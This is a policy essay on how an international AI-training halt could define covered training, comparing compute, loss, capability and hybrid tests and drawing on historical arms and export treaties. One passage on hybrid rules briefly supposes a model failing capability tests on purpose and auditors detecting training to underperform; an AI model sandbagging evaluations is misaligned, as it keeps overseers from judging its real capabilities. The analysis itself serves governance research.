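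Moonshot said that Cursor's work on Composer 2 included "continued pretraining" as well as reinforcement learning (quoted in Willison, 2026). A treaty that defined post-training by its small size or special purpose would not cover training like this. MIRI's definition does, because it includes any training after the original pretraining.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improvement two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth measure did not accelerate, perhaps because that measure allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But companies expanded reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer in the same few months, so these trends can't show how much of the acceleration a limit on post-training alone would have prevented.

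Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that training existing models to reason offered gains comparable to pretraining "for a tiny fraction of the cost", but only for a time. Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to use compute. If he is right, a low limit on post-training compute should prevent most of the remaining gains. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. In that case, better methods would allow larger gains within the same limit, as they do with pretraining.

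### Distillation and enlarged models

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the output of a stronger "teacher". Existing models would stay in use during a halt, so developers would always have teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos describe students that matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, and one that took 50 times less compute than its teacher. They recommend that regulators account for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold.

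The definition of training already covers distillation, because the student is trained, but drafters need to count its compute differently. If they multiplied the student's compute by ten, a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^24 and be unlawful. Adding the teacher's training compute would be much stricter, since nobody could then distil gpt-oss-120B. The multiplier is a better compromise because ordinary distillation mostly reproduces abilities the teacher already has, which is tolerable as long as existing models are not dangerous. In a related technique called kickstarting, however, the student can surpass its teacher.

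Enforcement would depend on knowing that a model had been trained on the outputs of a teacher model. Inspectors could ask where the data came from in any run above 10^22 FLOP, but it would be hard to catch a developer who used a smaller run, or text that someone else had generated and put online.

Developers can also add new parameters to a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. A developer might call the result a new model to claim MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP instead of the post-training limit of 10^23. The text should define any run that starts from existing weights as post-training, whatever the developer adds.

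### Longer reasoning and surrounding software

A model can also become more capable without changes to its weights. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. With enough reasoning, gpt-oss-120B might therefore perform some tasks as well as a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, longer reasoning doesn't completely replace training. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they could not do before with any amount of reasoning.

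Counting the computation a model uses to answer questions as training would be a mistake, because the agreement would then cover ordinary chatbot use. Monitoring large sites would help limit the volume of use, but a small, unmonitored cluster could still produce a few extremely well-reasoned answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. At full speed, 16 H100s could do a thousand times as much computation in about five seconds and a million times as much in about 80 minutes, or several times longer at realistic speeds.

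The training limit therefore has to allow in advance for models being run with much more computation than usual. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of capability known to be dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be dangerous in ordinary use, and longer reasoning can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, the limit should be 10^24 FLOP.

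Software built around a model raises the same problem. An agent program can have a model divide a task among copies of itself, store notes and learn from failed attempts. In the 2023 review, one such program improved performance on a programming test by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. It required no training but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. MIRI's definition of training sensibly leaves such software out, because including it would subject ordinary programmers to nuclear-style inspections. Instead, the technical body could test existing models with the best software available and lower the post-training limit if the results were worrying. If part of the software is itself a trained model, such as a verifier, its training compute should count towards the total for the model it assists.

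### Models that learn while deployed

Some future models may keep adjusting their weights as they work. MIRI's definition covers this, since it applies to any process that optimises parameters. European law is less clear. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a recital of the AI Act that counts compute for improving a model "prior to deployment", but under the Commission's guidelines developers should keep monitoring total compute throughout the model's life.

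When a model keeps learning while in use, its training run has no natural end. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 learned from every token it processed, its training would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 450 billion tokens, which would take 45 days for a service that handled ten billion tokens a day. The agreement should therefore count all weight changes since activation as one run. If each customer had a separately trained copy, each copy would have its own total until the developer merged them.

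A deployed model might instead learn by writing notes and rereading them later. Its weights would stay fixed, so the definition of training should exclude this, and the technical body would have to test the model together with its accumulated notes. Inspectors would find it hard to tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it had learned through notes or through weight changes, but they could compare its weights with the registered copy.

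## Hybrid definitions, compared on hard cases

A compute limit misses dangerous models trained with better methods, a loss limit misses reinforcement learning, and a capability test can't begin until training is partly done. Because these weaknesses differ, one test can catch training that another misses. A *hybrid definition* combines two or more tests by a stated rule, and the rule can matter as much as the tests.

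### How the joining rule changes the errors

Suppose that a compute limit and a capability test each miss 20 per cent of dangerous training runs and wrongly cover 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If an agreement covers every run that is covered by either measure, a dangerous run escapes only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. But the agreement also covers every harmless run that either measure wrongly covers, which is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 per cent of them. If the agreement instead covers only runs that are covered by both measures, it wrongly covers 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of harmless runs but misses 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36 per cent of dangerous ones.

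Drafters can also use compute as a filter to decide which runs testers must examine, then let the test decide which of those the halt covers. This is an "and" rule with a low compute threshold. The last row of the table assumes a filter that selects 95 per cent of dangerous runs and 40 per cent of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
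| Compute or capability | 4% | 19% |
| Compute and capability | 36% | 1% |
| Low compute filter, then a capability test | 24% | 4% |

In practice, the two tests' mistakes are seldom independent. An efficient training method gets a model past a compute limit but not past a capability test. If a model fails capability tests on purpose, its training compute can still be counted. Where the tests have opposite weaknesses, an "or" rule does better than in the table. But a determined developer could exploit both weaknesses at once, and if the same 20 per cent of dangerous runs evaded both tests, an "or" rule would be no better than a single test. An "and" rule is the easiest to game because the developer has to defeat only one test. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could often detect deliberate failure by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks and by having AI auditors check whether the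 company had trained it to underperform.

Heim and Koessler favour the filter for ordinary regulation. They would combine compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used ones. The number of users helps little in a halt, because a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it before it has any users outside. A filter also requires regulators to let training start. Anyone who thinks a single missed run could be fatal should therefore prefer an "or" rule, even though it will stop more work that is harmless.

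### Thresholds in existing law

Several governments already combine a compute threshold with other tests.

| Law | Compute threshold | How other tests join it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer can rebut the presumption of risk; the European Commission can designate models below the threshold | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
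| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | A similar revenue test, added by amendment | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | A lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European test is formally about capability, but a model can meet it through either its compute or designation by the Commission. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above the compute threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering criteria such as its benchmark results, training data and number of business users.

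Neither addition transfers easily to a halt. A developer who wanted to rebut the presumption before training would have to prove something about a model that did not yet exist. Designation would usually come too late, because it applies to a model that somebody has already built.

California combines its compute threshold with a revenue test. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a full safety framework. A start-up that raised billions from investors, sold nothing and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would not need a framework. The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, which is reasonable in a transparency law, but a halt should not include one because a developer's revenue doesn't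 indicate whether its model is dangerous.

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 combined its tests in a more complicated way. It covered models that either used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, or were distilled from such a model at a cost of over $5 million. The distillation clause covered cheaper models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

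The revoked US order used the subject of the training data as its second test, with a lower threshold for biological models because specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Heim and Koessler also mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute as one of several criteria for identifying "critical AI". The US and China, the two governments that matter most to a halt, have therefore both considered hybrid definitions, but neither has one in force nationally.

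None of these laws prohibits training. A company that crosses a threshold has to notify, test, report or protect its model, so a badly placed threshold means some extra work for its staff. Negotiators can draw on these laws for experience in counting compute and receiving notifications, but not in refusing permission.

### MIRI's ban, monitored band and technique list

The draft by Scher and colleagues adds other tests to its compute thresholds. In the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors check each run's methods against an approved list, and the technical body can demand checkpoints. It can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A developer who stays below the banned level of compute can therefore lose permission because of the training method or the model's capabilities or behaviors.

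The technique list covers model designs, tokenizers, training algorithms, ways of selecting and generating data, and ways of dividing work among chips. Because the list names what developers may use, a new method stays off limits until the technical body approves it. A list of forbidden methods would instead let developers use anything that nobody had thought to forbid. The list also helps inspectors detect restricted research, because an unfamiliar method in a developer's code is evidence that somebody has been doing it.

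The draft does not settle the date of the list, which is critical for an agreement on standby. A list of the methods in use at signature would prevent developers from applying several years of efficiency gains to permitted runs. It would also force them to return to outdated software on the day the halt began, and inspectors might struggle to recognise a new method that differed from an old one by a few lines of code. A list drawn up at activation would be much easier to follow, but it would approve everything invented during standby.

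The technical body can exempt a run above the ban threshold and supervise it, or it can presume approval for a category of runs within the monitored band. The draft names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and the body's director-general can add other activities deemed safe. The United States or China can veto any of these decisions. A separate article permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities.

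The list reduces under-inclusion in the monitored band, where permitted runs would otherwise become more dangerous each year as methods improve. The exemptions reduce over-inclusion, mainly above the ban threshold.

### Restricting an activity instead of a run

Another approach is to limit what companies may do with all their chips, instead of how large each training run may be. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, AI Futures Project, November 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to "capabilities R&D", the research and development that makes models more capable.

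Under their proposal, a company would log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owned it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs. A job would count as capabilities R&D if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also made models safer. Such jobs would include training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms, generating or filtering data, and using models internally to help with any of these. Answers served to customers would also count if the company later trained on them.

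In Dean and Larsen's example, a company without a cap devotes 66 per cent of its compute to capabilities and 19 per cent to customers. With the cap, capabilities fall to 20 per cent and customers receive 51 per cent, while safety research and misuse monitoring each grow from 4 to 11 per cent. The starting figures are plausible. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

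The main argument for restricting capabilities research is that a limit on large runs doesn't cover small experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if governments only delay large runs, companies will keep finding better methods that they can't yet use at full scale. These unused methods could cause a sudden jump in capability when large runs resumed, and other states could steal them in the meantime. A cap on capabilities research counts the experiments as well as the final run.

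Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute classified as something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements: restricting the activity should slow AI progress substantially, the definition should hold up when companies try to relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer to leave out some narrow safety work and product development, so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and the public can learn what models can do. If these exceptions prove too hard to judge, they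 would drop some of them. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than misclassify capabilities research as harmless.

They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This makes sense for slowing a company down, but some of the most valuable discoveries may take little compute. A few thousand experiments the size of Patel and Han's would hardly show up in a large company's accounts.

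Capping capabilities research at a share of a company's compute has another weakness when negotiators set the cap years in advance. If the company's total compute triples in a year, 20 per cent of the new total equals 60 per cent of the old one, so the company can still do almost as much capabilities research as it did before the cap. Negotiators would need an absolute limit, or a share that shrinks as companies buy chips.

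For a complete halt, the permitted share would be zero or close to it, and classification mistakes would be much more serious. A misclassified job that only uses up some of a company's allowance under a 15 per cent cap would be a violation under a ban. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000 of them. At the working speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 6,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days.

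The proposal's supporters don't present it as a halt. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think this is probably not enough and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable regime, possibly MIRI's agreement.

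Activity rules can also be part of a hybrid. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would name the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies would have incentives to move resources to safety or new applications only after crossing a threshold. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the compute cap to a deployment lag, a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. They think it would be best to have both if politics allowed, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect later.

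### Six hard cases

Suppose that states sign an agreement and activate it three years later. At signature, they choose a reference model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they want to prevent anyone from training a more capable one. During standby, the compute needed to match the reference model falls threefold a year, or 27-fold in total. The agreement could use any of four definitions:

- The compute definition uses MIRI's limits, 10^24 FLOP for a new model and 10^23 for post-training, and counts the whole run wherever it takes place.
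- The capability definition requires a run to stop when a checkpoint does better than the reference model in agreed tests.
- The loss definition requires pretraining to stop when the model's loss falls below the reference model's.
- The hybrid definition applies the compute limits but allows exemptions. Above 10^22 FLOP, it also prohibits methods missing from a list fixed at signature and stops any run whose checkpoint does better than the reference model.

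| Case | Better than the reference model? | Compute | Capability | Loss | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, old methods | No | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| New model, 9 × 10^23 FLOP, new methods | Yes | Not covered | Covered partway through | Covered partway through | Covered from the start |
| Old model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning | Yes | Covered | Covered partway through | Not covered | Covered from the start |
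| Weather model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Exempt, if approved |
| New model, 4 × 10^24 FLOP over 200 sites, old methods | Yes | Covered | Covered partway through | Covered partway through | Covered from the start |
| New agent program, no training | Yes | Not covered | Over the line, but no training to stop | Not covered | Not covered |

**A large run with old methods.** The developer uses less compute than the reference model took and no better methods, so the resulting model should be weaker. The compute and hybrid definitions still prohibit the run. The public loses little as long as it can use the reference model. An "and" rule would permit the run, but inspectors would have to make sure the developer didn't switch to better methods during it.

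**A run just under the limit with new methods.** With a 27-fold gain in efficiency, 9 × 10^23 FLOP is equivalent to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP without it, eight times what the reference model took. The new model would match the reference model after only 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth of the way through the run. Tests of capability or loss could stop the run soon after that, but by then somebody would have a model at the prohibited level. The hybrid stops the run beforehand because the code contains unlisted methods. If the technical body had added those methods to the list during standby, the hybrid too would have to rely on checkpoints.

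The loss verdict also assumes that the model is pretrained in the usual way, by predicting the next token. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company might instead train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words. Auditors would then have to decide whether the company was gaming the measure or had simply found a different way to train.

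**Heavy reinforcement learning on an old model.** The loss definition fails here because it measures only pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter models despite a cap on loss. The compute definition works because it has a separate limit for post-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining, partly because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent. Cursor's further training of Moonshot's model far exceeded that, so following their advice now would leave a large gap. SB 53 does count later training.

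The compute limit covers the training run for **a very large weather model**, even though the model can't write a sentence. A loss limit doesn't apply, since the model predicts temperature and pressure instead of text. Under the hybrid, the developer can apply for an exemption before starting. Inspectors would still have to watch the run, because the same chips could train a language model, but they could check fairly easily that the training data consisted of weather records.

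**A run across many sites.** Each of the 200 sites contributes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply in about two weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. An inspector at one site sees only half a per cent of the compute and needs records from the others to show that the run is too large. Tests of capability and loss have an advantage if every site holds a complete copy of the model, because an inspector can then test the result of the whole run at any one of them. The technique list might provide another clue, since it also covers methods of dividing work among chips. Inspectors would have to find at least one site before they could use any of these methods.

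**A new agent program with no training.** The program takes a permitted model past the reference model by giving it better tools. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists such improvements among the things that compute thresholds miss. A capability test would reveal the improvement, but there is no training run to suspend. The cap on capabilities research counts experiments and internal use of models, so it could limit work on such a program inside an AI company, but it would not reach a programmer at home. To prevent this kind of progress, negotiators would need rules on the use of models as well as a definition of covered training.

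### What the extra tests cost

The hybrid definition corrects the compute definition's mistakes on new methods and on weather models, but it requires the technical body to maintain a list of techniques, run capability tests and judge applications for exemption. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines twenty terms in its second article alone, and leaves important details to annexes that negotiators would still have to write. An adviser can explain a limit of 10^24 FLOP to a head of government in a minute. A hybrid is much harder to explain, and a leader who doesn't understand it may be reluctant to sign.

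Additional tests also do nothing about hidden chips. As Lifland argues, a company can evade almost any rule by doing the prohibited work on compute that auditors don't monitor.

Discretion is a more serious problem between rivals. MIRI's draft doesn't say which capabilities are "worrisome", and an American or Chinese inspector can withhold approval without meeting any stated standard of evidence. Inspectors could abuse this discretion, as Lifland and colleagues fear would happen with subjective risk assessments, and their bias would be hard to prove. If the United States vetoed a Chinese medical model for poor reasons, China could veto an American one in return, and soon neither country would approve the other's exemptions.

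When two tests disagree, the text also has to specify which result prevails. In MIRI's draft, a refusal by either power prevails. This suits people who think missing dangerous training is the worse error, but any deadlock between the two governments also stops harmless work.

Drafters could reduce discretion and disputes by writing the conditions of common exemptions into the text. An exemption for weather models might specify the permitted kinds of data, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and a short language test that the model must be unable to pass. Inspectors could then check each condition without agreeing on the developer's intentions.

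## How earlier agreements defined technology that kept changing

Governments have had to define changing technology before, in export rules for computers, arms treaties and the agreement that protects the ozone layer. They defined it by numerical limits, purposes and lists, and most of the definitions stayed in force long enough for their weaknesses to become clear.

### Computer exports and a limit that kept rising

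The closest precedent is a limit on computing power. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China and Russia. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit changed for civilian buyers in those countries.

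| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

*Export Controls* (2002), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described a nearly thousandfold rise in the export limit over eight years. That is about 2.4-fold a year, close to the estimated average gain in algorithmic efficiency for language models. But a halt would need to lower its limit as algorithms improved. Officials raised the export limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. By 2004 a new desktop performed at least 6,000 MTOPS, 30 times the level that had required a licence in 1992. Cheaper chips would create similar pressure to raise a training limit.

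The export limit followed the market more than any judgement about danger. By law, the president had to tell Congress how computers between the old and new limits could serve foreign militaries. GAO found that the justification for the 2002 increase did not do this adequately. Defense officials admitted that they had set the number based on the market and what they thought they could control. The justification named ten companies expected to sell computers of about 190,000 MTOPS soon, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. Harold Johnson of GAO had already warned the Senate, in *Export Controls* (2000), that officials relaxed the limits based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales. AI companies would have a similar interest in persuading a technical body that a limit was out of date.

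The limit also applied to each machine separately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Clusters were harder to operate than single machines, but a facility in India that the US government associated with weapons development was already advertising a cluster. A FLOP limit applied to each data centre would have the same weakness. American officials struggled to track even complete computers after they were sold, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were overdue.

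The US government took much longer to change the unit than to change the limit. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor benchmark, but the government kept it until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed for multimedia, and so overstated their scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The new formula counts operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second (teraflops). It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, the kind used in specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one at 2.5. According to the Bureau of Industry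 and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), the government raised the permitted performance again after an international agreement to do so.

AI training now depends on calculations with short numbers, which the 2006 formula leaves out. An H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, so the formula, though a sensible correction in 2006, would greatly understate the chip's speed today. When the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, it used a different measure, operations multiplied by bit length, along with a test of how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia soon designed chips for China with connections just slow enough to fall outside the rule, and officials rewrote it about a year later.

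Regulators can also overlook old numbers when they change related ones. One US rule exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from an additional review. After 1998 the main limit was far above that, so the exemption had no effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure. The numbers in MIRI's draft depend on each other in a similar way. If the technical body lowered the limit for new models tenfold and forgot to change the cluster size, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the new limit in 73 days, instead of the two years needed to reach the old one.

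International coordination was weak too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting states, sets its control levels by consensus. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the other members' limit was still 28,000. GAO pointed out that this gave American exporters an advantage. If a training agreement let each state set its own limit, the state with the highest limit would have a similar advantage.

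### A ban by purpose and a list beside it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. It counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. A laboratory could justify a few grams of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not a tonne. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, can therefore check what chemicals an owner has and how much, instead of relying only on the owner's stated intentions.

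Three lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Using a newly invented poison as a weapon is therefore illegal from the start, even if inspectors have no routine way to look for it.

The Novichoks, a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, tested this arrangement. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) report in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to list them, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly to avoid publicising a new class of poison. An AI agreement could face the same problem, since a public list of forbidden training methods would show developers which ones were worth trying. MIRI's list of approved methods has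 an advantage because it need not describe the dangerous ones.

The schedules did not change for 23 years. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in England. A woman died that summer after spraying herself with the same poison from a discarded perfume bottle. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the strictest schedule.

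The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has separate procedures for amending the treaty and for changing the schedules. An amendment fails if a single state votes against it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. Changing the schedules is much easier. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, states have another 90 to object, and the change normally takes effect 180 days after its approval is announced. The process takes about a year unless a state objects, in which case the full conference of member states decides.

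Russia objected and submitted a competing proposal, but later dropped the most disputed part of it. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the conference's subsequent decision, on 27 November 2019, to add the two families. The conference also adopted the rest of Russia's list. The changes took effect in June 2020, almost 20 months after the original proposal. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation" because the same states were deadlocked over the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

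The revised list still had gaps. Most of the new entries cover whole families of related molecules, but one names a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that states could develop unlisted variants of it, and recommended listing its whole family and another related one. In August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, apparently with a Novichok from the group left off the list. Delay created another gap, because states did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect. Russia had announced the demolition of its main Novichok research site a month after the attack on Skripal. A long standby period would give AI developers a similar chance to finish sensitive work and clear it away before anyone had to declare it.

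Kelle stresses the limitations of applying a general ban through lists, and recommends that states reaffirm and clarify the purpose test. An AI agreement could also combine a general ban with specific limits. A ban on training intended to produce a superintelligence would support the FLOP limits, and a developer could not defend a run merely by arguing that its method was new. But the purpose test would be much weaker for AI than it is for chemicals. A tonne of nerve agent has no peaceful use, whereas the training that makes a model better at ordinary programming may also make it better at AI research, so the type and quantity of training would not distinguish the two purposes.

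### Tightening limits by vote and adding substances by amendment

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It controls only the substances named in its annexes, originally five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons, and has no general purpose test. The protocol assigns each substance an ozone-depleting potential. A state calculates its total by multiplying the tonnes of each substance by that number and adding the results. CFC-11 has a potential of 1 and CFC-115 has a potential of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of CFC-115 count the same as 60 tonnes of CFC-11.

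The parties can tighten the limits on listed substances, or correct the weights, without ratification. They must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Six months after official notification, the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. To add a substance, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

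The quick procedure worked well for CFCs. The original text would have halved their use by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. States used the slow procedure for a harder case, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) with which manufacturers had replaced many CFCs. HFCs do not deplete ozone but warm the climate. States proposed controlling them in 2009, adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 and brought it into force in 2019. The amendment has 175 parties, compared with 198 for the original protocol.

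Under a compute agreement, lowering the limit could follow the quick procedure, while covering a new way of building AI might need the slow one. Developers would have a reason to move to whatever the text left out, much as Kaplan fears that a loss limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. The protocol's weights also resemble a correction for algorithmic efficiency, except that a FLOP contributes more capability as methods improve, while the damage done by a tonne of CFC-11 stays the same. Under the protocol, chemical companies could also sell substitutes to the same customers, an advantage that a halt would lack because a company forbidden to train a better model would have no equivalent product to offer.

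### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and "other physical principles"

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to cover technology that did not exist yet. The treaty defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and described such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Each side could deploy a small number of these at fixed sites on land. Article V prohibited both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

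Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, covered future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If somebody created components that could replace the missiles, launchers or radars, the two states would discuss specific limits and agree on them through the amendment procedure.

For 13 years this caused little trouble. In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced a broader interpretation, which would let it develop and test space-based lasers for its missile defence programme. It argued that the treaty's definition covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. If the treaty had already covered new systems, it said, Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary. On this reading, lasers were subject only to the statement, which restricted deploying them but not developing or testing them.

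Defenders of the traditional reading, including the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that the word "currently" showed that the list of components was only illustrative, and that Article V therefore prohibited space-based systems of every kind. On this reading, Agreed Statement D still had a purpose, because the treaty allowed both sides to develop fixed land-based systems and they needed a rule for deploying new kinds. This reading explains more of the text because it gives every clause a function.

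After protests from Congress and allies, the administration said it would follow the traditional interpretation in practice but insisted that the broad one was legally correct. Senator Sam Nunn rejected the broad interpretation in 1987 after studying the ratification debates and negotiating record, and Congress restricted funding for tests that depended on that interpretation. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

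A promise to discuss unknown technology is of little use unless it comes with a rule for what developers may do in the meantime. If an AI agreement promised only to discuss "new training paradigms", a company that invented one could claim that it was free to use it until its rivals agreed otherwise, and its government could prolong the talks. The ABM Treaty's drafters could have prevented the dispute over new technology by adding one sentence stating that Article V applied to systems using any technology. MIRI's approved list provides such a rule for training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

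If the agreement stayed on standby for years, disputes of this kind would be more likely, because new officials would be interpreting an untested text. Negotiators could attach worked examples that record agreed answers to questions such as whether a model that keeps learning after deployment is still in training. The examples would not cover every invention, but they would make it harder for later officials to reinterpret the basic terms.

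### Kilotons and tons

A number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase about future physics, but states can still disagree about how to measure it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the same amount of explosive energy in any year, so the unit did not become outdated.

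Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, where the United States had calibrated many of its estimates. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an American test of the same yield. If seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the difference in rock adds 0.3, then without a correction a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 380.

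In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with compliance. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. A new protocol then allowed on-site measurements, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. For AI, negotiators could avoid part of this delay by having American and Chinese inspectors count the same small training runs during standby and resolve any differences before a possible violation depended on the count.

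The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit a year would not count as violations, since weapon designers could not predict yields exactly. A training limit needs less tolerance of this kind because a developer can stop training at a chosen number of FLOP.

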